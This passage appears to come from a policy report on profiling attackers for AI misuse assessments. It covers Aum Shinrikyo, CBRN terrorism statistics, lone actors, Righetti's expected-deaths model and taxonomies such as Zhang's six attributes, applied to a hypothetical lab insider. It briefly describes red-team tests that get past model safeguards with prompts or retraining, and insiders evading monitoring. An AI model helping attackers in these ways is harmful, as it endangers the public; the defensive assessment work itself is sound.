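Researchers also distinguish formal groups, small cells and lone actors. The cells START describes typically have two to nine members who share an ideology but are not under a larger organisation's direct control. How attackers are organised affects both their capability and their restraint, since a lone actor has no colleagues to help with the work or object to it.

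Terrorists also differ in whether they accept death or capture, which Sandia's matrix scores as intensity. This is only one part of willingness, because someone who would die in an attack may still refuse to spend a year on tedious and dangerous preparation, or to use a weapon that could kill their own family.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, the money and the trained staff for mass killing. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Bale and Ackerman note that Aum was the first non-state group to use a true chemical warfare agent, although others had used toxic chemicals before.

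Aum recruited chemists from Japanese universities and built a three-storey production plant. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites estimates that the sect was worth between $500 million and $2 billion and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. That spending is six times RAND's maximum budget for an OC4 operation.

The attack killed twelve people and injured more than a thousand. Tucker thinks a conventional bomb would probably have killed more. Aum had made the sarin hurriedly and badly, and its method of release was crude. It had also weakened the sarin so that the attackers could escape before the fumes overcame them. Their unwillingness to die probably saved lives.

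Aum's biological programme went even worse. Tucker counts ten failed attacks between 1990 and 1995, and members reportedly caught a disease they were preparing as a weapon. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, may have caught it too.

People draw opposite conclusions from Aum's failure. If a rich sect with its own chemists failed, a lone beginner seems very unlikely to succeed. But Tucker also thinks that a better-made chemical weapon could easily have killed or injured thousands, so Aum may not have been far from a catastrophe. Its main weakness was poor work, and a model might have helped by pointing out mistakes. The sect also rushed, probably because it feared a police raid, and a model could hardly have changed that.

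A group that only wanted deaths could have killed more people with a different weapon and a small part of Aum's budget. Righetti cites an estimate that al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. NDU Press (2018) lists other reasons to want weapons like Aum's, including covert delivery, making an area unusable for a long time, and status among rivals. An interest in them is therefore weak evidence that a group wants to kill as many people as possible.

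*Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction* compares the al-Qaeda and Islamic State programmes and proposes three conditions for using such weapons: a decision by the leaders, the right materials and technical skill. Aum's leaders had certainly decided to use them, but the sect was not skilled enough. Harmouch (2026) argues that the technical barriers that once limited such weapons to states are eroding. If so, the leaders' decision matters more now than it did in 1995.

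### Which attackers seek these weapons

Tucker's book covers twelve groups and individuals from 1945 to 1998, chosen because the academic literature cited them most often. They include left-wing groups such as the Weather Underground, right-wing groups such as the Minnesota Patriots Council, and the Rajneeshees, a religious community that contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon in 1984. Tucker and the other contributors used court documents, declassified files and, where possible, interviews with the former terrorists.

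The book gives a good picture of individual motives, but it can't show which types of group are most likely to seek such weapons, because it includes only cases where someone sought them or was reputed to have done so. To find out whether religious groups are more interested than others, researchers also need to know about the religious groups that were never interested.

Later statistical studies include such groups. *Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) covers terrorist organisations around the world. *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism* (McCann, 2021) uses a new dataset that includes individuals. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) follows insurgent groups over time and covers both what they had attacked and where they were based.

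| Study | Sample | Associated with pursuit of CBRN weapons | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asal and colleagues, 2012 | Terrorist organisations worldwide | Alliances; a base in an authoritarian country with fairly strong global connections | No significant relationship |
| McCann, 2021 | Individuals and groups | Acting as an individual; a base in a country with little ethnic division | Islamic ideology among the strongest predictors |
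| Asal and colleagues, 2023 | 140 insurgent groups, 1998–2012 | Attacks on cultural sites | Not the main finding |

The 2012 and 2021 results on religion don't conflict quite as directly as they seem to, because Asal and colleagues tested religious ideology in general, while McCann tested Islamic ideology in particular. The nonsignificant result also doesn't show that there is no relationship, since real effects are hard to detect when very few groups seek the weapons.

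The result can also depend on who counts as religious. START's current database records 593 plots and attacks with CBRN weapons between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were carried out or attempted. Islamist, Sikh and cult attackers account for 34 per cent of those 284. START counts anti-abortion attackers separately, but many of them could reasonably count as religious, and adding them raises the share to 42 per cent.

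The 2023 finding about cultural sites may be more useful than another ideological label, because an analyst can observe what a group attacks more easily than what its members believe. Asal and colleagues interpret such attacks as a sign that a group is willing to break taboos for shock value, which would also make it more willing to use unconventional weapons. This is their interpretation of a correlation.

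### How few cases there are

Asal and colleagues count 433 attacks with CBRN weapons among the 181,691 terrorist incidents in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2017, or 0.24 per cent. START's older database, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN by Non-state actors (POICN), also includes plots that never led to an attack. It had 517 cases for 1990 to 2017, and a weapon was used in 224 of them.

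Many of these cases are not independent. Binder attributes the largest surges in attacks to Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, almost all the events it reported in 35 years. If a statistical model treated such events as separate evidence about a type of attacker, its estimates would mostly describe a few organisations.

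Most of the cases are also poor evidence about the threat of an epidemic. Chemical agents feature in 77 per cent of the events in START's current database, so a study of interest in "CBRN weapons" is largely a study of interest in chemical ones. Only 28 of the 284 attacks or attempts used a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have used toxins, poisons that don't spread from person to person. At least 43 per cent of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, in circumstances very different from those of a person using a chatbot at home.

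The attacks also caused few known deaths for a 35-year period, 546 in total. Only 65 of the 284 attacks are known to have killed anyone with the agent itself, although the records for another 28 are too poor to tell.

The database's contents also depend on how cases come to light. Right-wing extremists and anti-abortion activists each appear in 22 events, but only two of the right-wing events were attacks, while all of the anti-abortion events were. Right-wing plotters may be less capable, but closer police attention could produce the same pattern, because an unfinished plot enters the database only if somebody discovers and reports it.

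### Lone actors

AI misuse assessors are particularly interested in lone actors, because a model might replace some of the help that a group provides. McCann found that acting as an individual was one of the strongest predictors of interest in CBRN weapons. Yet formal groups account for 64 per cent of the events in START's database, and individuals for only 14 per cent. These findings are compatible because a regression estimates how likely each kind of actor is to seek the weapons, while a share of events also depends on how many actors of each kind there are and how many plots each produces.

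Sources also disagree about the far right because they count differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats from Europe's Garage Extremists* describes far-right CBRN terrorism as mostly the work of lone actors. But in START's database of perpetrators, 31 of 56 right-wing extremists belonged to formal groups and only 12 acted alone. The database counts people rather than plots, so a plot with ten members counts ten times.

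Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, used START's data to compare lone actors and small cells with formal organisations. Plots by lone actors and cells were cruder, smaller and less frequent, and had more to do with narrow or personal concerns than with a shared religion or nation. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, an account of a talk by Pinson, covers 458 cases between 1990 and 2011. It reports that 51 per cent of the cases involving lone actors or cells reached an attack, compared with 42 per cent of those involving formal organisations.

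That higher rate may reflect easier plans. Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors largely fit their ambitions to their abilities. If so, a record of modest plots doesn't show that lone actors wanted nothing larger. Some may have settled for what they could do, and might attempt more if a model made them more capable.

Researchers know more about lone terrorists in general than about those who seek CBRN weapons. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone terrorists and found no uniform profile. Their attacks were rarely sudden, and in most cases other people knew beforehand about the attacker's grievance, extremist views or intention to use violence. This gives friends and police a chance to intervene, including in a plot that uses an AI model. But the study did not test who becomes interested in CBRN weapons, so it does not show which lone actors would ask a model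 about pathogens.

*The Base Rate Study* compares lone terrorists with a sample of the general population, a comparison group that much research on insiders lacks. The terrorists more often had criminal convictions, military experience, a history of substance abuse or a diagnosed mental disorder, and were more often unemployed. They were less likely to have attended university. If the same is true of lone terrorists who want to cause an epidemic, they have tended to lack the education to do it. This has offered some protection, which an AI model would weaken if it made up for the missing education.

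### Attackers with no clear ideology

Official categories usually require an attacker to have a cause. *Understanding the role of grievance and fixation in lone actor violence* explains that Australia and New Zealand, for example, define a terrorist act as one that advances a political, religious or ideological cause. British law has a similar test, and an attack in 2024 showed that it can be awkward.

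In July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Police found the poison ricin and an al-Qaeda training manual among his possessions. He pleaded guilty to murder, to making the poison and to a terrorism offence for having the manual. Police still did not treat the killings as terrorism, because they had found no cause he was trying to advance. Prevent, the British programme for people at risk of becoming terrorists, had received three referrals about him and closed them all.

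In 2025 the FBI began using a new category, "nihilistic violent extremists", to describe some suspects. It means roughly that their goals come from hatred of society at large and a wish to see it collapse. The category covers very different conduct, from plans for mass violence to online networks that coerce children into harming themselves, so an assessor can't tell from the category alone whether someone in it might want a pathogen.

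In May 2025 a man who believed that people should not be born bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. The FBI called the attack terrorism and said he had nihilistic ideas. According to court documents, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Righetti lists opposition to human birth, doomsday cult beliefs and ecological extremism among the possible motives for starting an epidemic.

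Some researchers have largely stopped sorting lone attackers by ideology. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* describes a move towards a single broad category of people who attack because of a grievance, political or not. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* reviews earlier comparisons of lone terrorists with school shooters, workplace killers and assassins of public figures. Those studies found that many of the differences between these groups were superficial, and that grievances and personal crises were common in all of them, as they are among disgruntled insiders.

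The broader category works better for AI misuse, because a model's help is just as dangerous to victims whether or not the attacker is ideologically motivated. START's own records show how much a focus on ideology can miss. It found 12 individuals whose CBRN attacks had each killed at least five people, 203 in total, and all 12 had criminal motives. Only one was known to have an advanced education. START now has a separate database for criminal cases, which contains 71 events so far.

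An attacker who has an unusual weapon also may not use it. The Southport attacker made ricin but killed with a knife. START's data include 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and 12 of those led to a plot with conventional weapons. If a model refuses to help with a pathogen, someone who wants to kill may therefore switch to a conventional weapon, though a bomb or a knife can't start an epidemic.

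### Turning capability into expected deaths

Motive has little bearing on what a model can do, but it does affect how many people would use the model to cause harm. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimates this effect for one narrow threat: one to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, who make a virus and start an epidemic. The model multiplies six numbers:

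*expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D*

- *A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money.
- *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- *O* is the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory, such as avoiding the police.
- *R* is the share who would try in a given year, which Righetti defines as at least a month's work.
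- *E* is the chance that a release causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.
- *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

A × L × O gives the number of people who could carry out the attack. R accounts for intent separately and converts that number into attacks per year.

Righetti estimates R at 0.3 per million a year for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 for people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 0.01 for everyone else. Biologists get the highest rate because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to expect success.

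Righetti then supposes that an AI system raises the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus from 1 to 11 per cent and also helps with planning. In this scenario the success rate for biologists doubles, and R doubles for the two less expert groups, because more people might try if they thought they could succeed. The table multiplies Righetti's central estimates.

| Group | Capable people, before | Attacks per 1,000 years, before | Capable people, with AI | Attacks per 1,000 years, with AI |
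|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 19,500 | 5.9 | 39,000 | 11.7 |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 1.6 | 572,000 | 34.3 |
| Everyone else | 26,000 | 0.3 | 520,000 | 10.4 |
| Total (before rounding) | 97,500 | 7.7 | 1,131,000 | 56.4 |

Before the AI system is introduced, biologists with doctorates make up a fifth of the capable people but account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks. With the system, science graduates account for about 60 per cent of them. An assessor who looked only at capability would have focused on the wrong group before the system was introduced.

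The number of capable people rises almost twelvefold, but attacks rise only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Part of that increase comes from assuming that AI makes more people try. If R stayed the same for everyone, attacks would rise about 4.4-fold.

Righetti puts E at 20 per cent, which gives about 1.5 epidemics per 1,000 years before AI and 11 with it. This is close to Righetti's own results of 0.15 and 1.05 per cent a year, from simulations that vary all the inputs. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. They could see Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would have been.

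### How long an attacker would keep trying

Righetti also considers perseverance, which affects the laboratory success rate, L. After comparing past terrorist plots with survey answers, Righetti assumes that about half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of the attackers who work for one month, roughly 1/*t* would still be working after *t* months, or 32 per cent after three months and 8 per cent after a year.

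A model that cut the work from a year to three months would therefore quadruple the number of people willing to finish it, even if nobody became more determined. But a model that sped up only the later stages of a long project might make little difference, because most people would have given up before reaching them. Righetti calculates from the survey's median answers that people willing to work for at least six months account for 85 per cent of science graduates' current chance of success.

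Laboratory trials measure this poorly. The Active Site participants had a fixed schedule and staff to keep them safe. An attacker working alone would have neither. They might turn to an easier weapon after the first failure, much as Aum turned to sarin when its biological weapons failed.

### Should assessors leave motive out?

The best reason to leave out motive is that nobody can measure it well. Righetti's range for R among biologists is 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. An evaluator who carefully measured a doubling of laboratory success would then have to multiply it by a number that could be ten times too high or too low.

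The available methods give different estimates. Righetti uses past CBRN cases to estimate a rate of about 0.01 per million for science graduates, and an analogy with plots to assassinate US presidents to get about 0.1. Experts and forecasters in a survey gave estimates of 1 to 100 per million for biologists, which Righetti considers too high. The top of that range does seem too high, because with about 150,000 such biologists it would mean 15 new attempts a year.

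Public records probably miss many attempts, though. They contain about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves, so even a complete record might not predict the next decade. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

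An AI developer might add that outsiders can check whether a model meets a capability threshold. If the threshold also depended on intent, a company that wanted to release a model could argue that hardly anyone would misuse it, and nobody could prove the company wrong. Intel also left motive out of its attacker library at first, but added it later.

Capability can't be converted into risk without an estimate of how often people will use it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard insurance model to rare AI disasters. If disasters happen λ times a year on average and each causes an average loss of μ, the expected annual loss is λμ, so knowing only μ isn't enough to tell a serious risk from a negligible one.

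A developer that refuses to estimate λ still relies on a guess about it when it decides that a safeguard is worth the inconvenience to honest customers, because that decision assumes enough people would otherwise misuse the model. Righetti values the additional 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion. If R were ten times lower for every group, the figure would be about $10 billion, which might justify fewer restrictions.

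Assessors can calculate how many times a model multiplies the risk without knowing R, if everyone is equally likely to try and the model doesn't change that likelihood. R then cancels when they divide the risk with the model by the risk without it. They can say that the model has tripled the risk without knowing how large the risk was, but a tripled risk could still be tiny. Neither condition holds in Righetti's estimates, which is why attacks rise less than the number of capable people.

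Motive means the same in an AI misuse assessment as it does in protecting a target, but having a model can change an attacker's motive somewhat. Someone who would never spend a year on an attack with a 1 per cent chance of success might spend three months on one with a 20 per cent chance. News coverage of what models can do could also give people the idea of attacking, although Righetti notes that COVID-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

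Estimating R before release is the hardest part, and assessors should give a wide range for it, separately from their measurements of the model. Carpenter and colleagues warn against inferring future risks only from past events. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and another, working independently, estimate how likely each is and how much harm it would do. Governments could probably narrow the range more than any AI company, because police and intelligence agencies know about plots they never made public.

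## Combining the dimensions in one attacker profile for AI misuse

To test a model against a particular kind of attacker, an assessor has to combine skill, resources, access and motive in one description. RAND, Sandia and the Defense Science Board combined dimensions to help people defend networks and secrets. Two newer schemes describe people who might misuse AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, set out four types of biological attacker in 2024. In 2026 Zhang proposed six attributes that could describe any attacker who uses AI for a cyberattack or a CBRN weapon.

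### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang wrote the taxonomy as a master's capstone project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mainly for developers that publish their models' weights. Before testing a model, the assessor chooses a tier for each of the six attributes, or a range of tiers if unsure about the attacker. These choices make up the profile.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis |
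|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S1–S5) | Types prompts into existing products | Achieves what the field thought impossible | STIX grades of sophistication |
| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery | Theories of skill and tacit knowledge |
| Organisational capacity (C1–C5) | One to four people who share all the work | An institution of 100 or more | A typology applied to 254 cases of terrorist organisation |
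| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Partly a model for analysing network intrusions |
| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Costs of past attacks |
| Time horizon (T1–T5) | Under a day | Over six months | Terrorists' planning times and the length of network intrusions |

Zhang splits skill into technical sophistication and prior domain knowledge. The first covers only skill with AI models, such as running one on rented computers or retraining it. The second is what the attacker already knows about biology, chemistry or hacking, "independent of what AI can provide". An assessor therefore doesn't have to decide whether a model's expertise counts as the attacker's own, a problem that arises with the STIX grades.

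The infrastructure tiers distinguish use from control. A student who works in a university laboratory is at I2, because the university can withdraw permission. A laboratory owner is at I3, and I4 covers much larger facilities.

The evidence behind the tiers is uneven. For funding, Zhang relied mostly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost $50,000 or less. Most of those plotters would therefore fall into the bottom two tiers. A few expensive cases, such as Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, support the upper tiers. Zhang describes the top tier as a preliminary attempt.

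For the time dimension, Zhang used a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, of which only 272 had usable dates. The slowest quarter of these took at least 286 days to plan, so they all share the top tier, whether they took ten months or three years. The cyber figures instead measure how long intruders were inside a network before anyone noticed (a median of 14 days in 2025). Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both sources as rough proxies.

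The profile is meant to determine how evaluators design a test. For an attacker at S1, evaluators try to get past the model's safeguards with prompts alone, but for an attacker at S4 they may also retrain the model. They can give the model the steps the attacker could already do, so that it doesn't fail on something the attacker wouldn't need help with. For a larger organisation, they could run several sessions and divide the work among participants. The attacker's budget also matters, because the UK's AI Security Institute found that models succeeded at more cyber tasks when evaluators let them process more text, which costs more. A test run on a small budget may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

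### What the six attributes leave out

Motive is not one of the six dimensions. Zhang followed a published method for building taxonomies, which begins with deciding what the classification should capture, and chose the capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI. Motive isn't a capacity, so it was left out. The written descriptions of Zhang's two sample attackers include their motives (one is ideologically committed and the other wants money), but the scores don't.

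Time horizon partly reintroduces motive, because Zhang defines it as how long an attacker pursues a harmful objective, which depends on determination as well as free time. An assessor who puts someone at T5 is assuming that they will not give up after a month.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that misuse does more damage when the people who adopt a new AI capability are both highly capable and intent on causing a lot of harm. Two groups with identical scores on Zhang's six attributes could differ greatly in how much harm they intend, which is a reason to record motive separately.

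The taxonomy also has no attribute for access to the model. This is reasonable for published weights, but an assessor of a model with vetted access would need to add access as a seventh attribute.

### How Zhang checked the taxonomy

The method Zhang followed sets eight objective and five subjective conditions for a finished taxonomy, and Zhang reports that the taxonomy meets all thirteen. It is concise, for example, because it has six attributes, and a 1956 psychology paper put the limit of manageable complexity at about seven.

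This is weak evidence, partly because Zhang was both designer and judge. The first objective condition requires the designer to examine all the objects, in this case attackers, or a representative sample. Zhang met the condition by reviewing literature about attackers, not by classifying a sample of them. Another condition requires the tiers of an attribute not to overlap, but a team of four fits both C1, which covers up to four people, and C2, which starts at roughly four.

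None of the thirteen conditions covers whether two people would give the same attacker the same scores, and Zhang did not test this. The two sample profiles suggest that they often might not. One describes a radicalised graduate researcher with little experience of AI beyond "basic consumer interfaces". That matches the definition of S1, but Zhang gives the researcher S2, the tier for people who run their own models. The other describes five criminals with "intermediate technical fluency" who work with rented infrastructure. Zhang scores them S3, although the tier labelled "Intermediate" is S2. Zhang also scores them I3, the tier for infrastructure that the attacker controls, although rented equipment belongs to someone else. Zhang may have had good reasons for all three scores, but another rater who had only the definitions could easily have chosen differently.

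### CLTR's four types of biological attacker

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reproduces CLTR's types and experts' expectations of how much each type would benefit from two abilities of AI models, expert-level scientific reasoning and troubleshooting practical laboratory work.

| Type | Expertise | Facilities | Expected uplift from reasoning | Expected uplift from troubleshooting |
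|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately capable groups (hundreds of researchers) | Doctoral, but not world-class | Sophisticated | Considerable | Moderate |
| Somewhat capable groups (tens of researchers) | Doctoral, in narrow fields | Possibly moderately sophisticated | Considerable | Significant |
| Highly skilled individuals | Postdoctoral, in specific fields | Limited | Considerable | Significant |
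| Novices | Below undergraduate level | Basic, at home | None listed | Significant |

These are the experts' hypotheses, not measurements. The experts expected troubleshooting help to matter for novices, but the Active Site trial did not confirm this for models from mid-2025. CLTR's approach still suits AI misuse better than a ranking by strength, because it links each type of attacker to a particular kind of help. For example, the experts did not expect the strongest groups to gain the most from troubleshooting help.

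The four types include individuals with less than an undergraduate education in biology and individuals with postdoctoral expertise, but no individuals in between. This leaves out people with only a biology degree, who are roughly the people OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their thresholds for known biological weapons. Zhang notes that CLTR also rated individuals and groups on scales of ability in biological research, AI research, and training and customising models. An assessor could describe a graduate with those scales, but not with the four types alone.

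### One laboratory employee in every scheme

Consider a hypothetical laboratory employee who has a grievance against the employer, $20,000 in savings, a year to spend and lawful access to the laboratory. Most classification schemes need more detail than that, so suppose the employee also has a biology degree, several years of practical experience and ordinary computer skills, works alone, and is willing to risk prison but not death.

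| Scheme | The employee's place | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | Tier I at most | Skill in cyberattack |
| RAND, if an AI company is the target | About OC1 | Little security expertise and no inside access |
| RAND, if the laboratory is the target | OC3 | Authorised access |
| Sandia | Level 7 of 8 | Number of matching scores |
| OpenAI | "Novice" | A basic relevant technical background |
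| Anthropic | Basic technical background | A science degree |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced" | Resources, without figures |
| CLTR | Between novice and highly skilled individual | Education |
| Zhang | S1, P4, C1, I2, F2, T5 | Six separate scores |

The Defense Science Board ranked only cyberattackers, so its ranking doesn't account for the employee's laboratory training. RAND puts insiders in OC3, but Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who wrote its definitions, meant the AI company's own employees, and this employee has access to a freezer at a different organisation. Even in an attack on an AI company, the employee would fit RAND's categories poorly, with OC1 skills, twice OC2's maximum budget and as much time as an OC4 operation.

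Sandia's matrix gives the strangest result. The employee's scores are "ones" of technical personnel, "months to years" of time, low knowledge of both computers and physical systems, high access, and (by assumption) medium intensity and stealth. Five of these seven scores match Level 7, and no other level matches more than three. But Level 7 describes a group with "tens" of technical personnel and low access, so it misses the two most important facts about this attacker, who works alone and already has access.

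The result also depends on a doubtful choice about how to score laboratory skill. Sandia's matrix has no column for biology, and an analyst might reasonably count some of that skill as knowledge of physical systems. Raising the score for physical systems to medium produces a tie between Levels 6 and 7.

The AI developers disagree because they define skill levels differently, as Zhang's April 2026 survey shows. OpenAI would call the employee a novice. Microsoft's example of a "medium-skilled actor" is someone with a science or technical education, which fits the employee well. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes an "individual with only introductory biology experience", and the employee has much more than that. A statement that a model "does not help novices" could therefore cover the employee at one company but not at another.

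Zhang's scores preserve the most detail. They show an attacker with strong practical knowledge, institutional access and plenty of time, but little money and no colleagues. P4 is for people who can carry out and troubleshoot work independently, though a cautious rater might choose P3 for someone without an advanced degree.

The grievance affects none of these placements, except that RAND gives disgruntled employees as an example of OC3. Intel's library would list it as a motive. In every other scheme in the table, a contented colleague with the same training, savings and free time would get almost the same placement.

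### The same employee with a capable model

Now suppose that the employee can use a capable AI model that writes and runs software as well as answering questions.

| Property | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI (S) | S1 | Perhaps S2 or S3, if the model sets up other software |
| Domain knowledge (P) | P4 | P4 by definition, with expert advice on unfamiliar subjects |
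| Organisation (C) | C1 | C1, with some of the desk work of a team |
| Infrastructure (I) | I2 | I2 |
| Money (F) | F2 | F2, but it buys more computer work |
| Time (T) | T5 | T5, but some tasks take less of it |
| Grievance | Not scored | Not scored; the employee may be readier to act if success seems more likely |

Of the six scores, only the one for skill with AI itself is likely to change, so the profile can't show uplift. This isn't a flaw, since Zhang intended the profile as a starting point, but the assessor needs a second set of estimates for what the employee could achieve with the model.

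The other schemes differ in how they account for the model's help. If the model finds unknown software flaws, the employee's Defense Science Board tier becomes ambiguous. On RAND's scale, an attack on an AI company could rise by a level or two. Sandia's rules exclude outside expertise, so the employee stays at Level 7. If an analyst ignored those rules and raised both knowledge scores to medium, the employee would move up only one level, to Level 6. The AI developers' labels don't change, because they describe the person before the model helps.

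None of these changes shows how much more harm the employee could do. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, experts in the relevant field are likely to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while people from neighbouring fields are likely to use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. The employee could belong to either group, depending on how close their daily work is to the intended attack. For the similar case of the graduate researcher, Zhang recommends testing whether a model helps doctoral or postdoctoral participants with planning, and putting less weight on tests of factual knowledge.

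The employee's position also weakens some safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that insiders can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring. If the laboratory belongs to one of the vetted access schemes, the employee may have access to a less restricted model at work.

Much of the danger in this case exists without AI, however. In *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis recommends comparing AI-enhanced risks with those that exist without AI, and warns that focusing only on AI could distract from existing gaps in biosecurity. Requiring a second signature on the freezer log might reduce the risk from this employee more than adding another filter to the model.

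Investigators face the opposite problem, because they see the attack first and have to infer the attacker's profile. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quoted Anthropic in September 2026 as saying that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. If the employee broke into the laboratory's own network with a model's help, investigators might well look for a professional gang instead.

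### The price of more dimensions

Zhang's tiers allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 profiles, more than three times as many as Sandia's matrix could have held. Adding Intel's ten motives would bring the total to 125,000, too many to run an uplift trial for each profile.

Evaluators could instead start from one standard profile and change one attribute at a time. The starting profile uses six of the 29 tiers, so covering the rest would take 23 more profiles, or 24 in all. With about 150 participants in each trial, as in the Active Site study, that would still require about 3,600 people. This method would also miss the effect of attributes that matter only in combination. For example, a person with both laboratory access and laboratory skill is dangerous, but either may be of little use without the other.

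*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also proposes that evaluators measure five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Measuring all five for 24 profiles would require 120 results.

Many of the 12,500 profiles describe almost no real attackers, because the attributes depend on one another. Attackers with money can buy equipment, a laboratory job usually requires training, and an institution of a hundred people seldom has less than $1,000. Zhang states that the choice of tier on one attribute doesn't constrain the others, but this is true only of the form an assessor fills in.

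Each extra attribute also gives raters another chance to disagree. If two raters have a 90 per cent chance of choosing the same tier on each attribute, independently of the other attributes, they would agree on all six 53 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per attribute, they would agree on all six 26 per cent of the time.

There are no good data on how often raters of attackers agree. Zhang's closest evidence comes from finance, where agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six such agencies in 2022 and found that their ratings correlated at between 0.38 and 0.71. At the lower figure, one agency's ratings account for about 14 per cent of the variation in another's (0.38 squared).

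Zhang uses this study to argue for a shared taxonomy, because the agencies had chosen different attributes. But those choices explained only 38 per cent of the divergence. Most of the rest presumably came from how the agencies measured and weighted the attributes they shared. If the same holds for attackers, agreeing on six attributes would still leave more than half of the disagreement. Raters would also need worked examples and practice, and somebody would have to check their scores against each other.

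### A few standard profiles or a full description

If every developer tested its models against the same four or five attacker profiles, outsiders could compare the results, and evaluators could learn how to recruit suitable participants. Narrow profiles also make harder calculations possible, such as estimating expected deaths. Righetti could do this for only one narrow profile, and says that other threats, such as anthrax or state programmes, need their own analysis.

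But raters can agree on a standard profile and still be wrong. Two analysts who followed Sandia's matrix would both put the laboratory employee at Level 7, even though that level describes a group without access.

Full descriptions make such errors visible. Zhang argues that a label such as "moderately capable" could cover both the graduate researcher and the five criminals, although they need different tests. The researcher already has the scientific knowledge and might want help with planning. The criminals are better with AI but know less about their target, so evaluators should test whether a model speeds up their research. Full descriptions also show when baselines differ. Zhang points out that if two developers measure uplift for different people, each is measuring from "a different zero", and readers may not notice.

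Assessors could combine the two approaches by agreeing on a few standard attackers and describing each one in full, including motive and access to the model. They would use the standard set to compare models and write a new profile only when a specific threat required it. This would keep the number of trials manageable, and a reader who disagreed with a result could see which assumption to dispute.

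The choice of attackers therefore matters a great deal, and evenly spaced levels of strength would be a poor way to make it. For example, the list should include a trained laboratory employee who works alone and has a laboratory and a year available. This person has more training than the novices in the Active Site and Amazon trials, but lacks the team and expert support considered in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

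Developers might also prefer to test for attackers whom their models hardly help. Zhang proposes that they publish their attacker profiles in their safety policies and explain in each model's documentation how the tests reflected them. An outside body would check that the documentation matched the policy and keep a public register of which tiers the tests had covered, with dangerous details removed. The register would make it harder for developers to swap attackers after seeing the results, and other researchers could see which attackers no test had covered. But Zhang's audit would only check that a developer had addressed all six attributes and followed its own plan, so a developer could pass even if it had profiled the wrong attacker.
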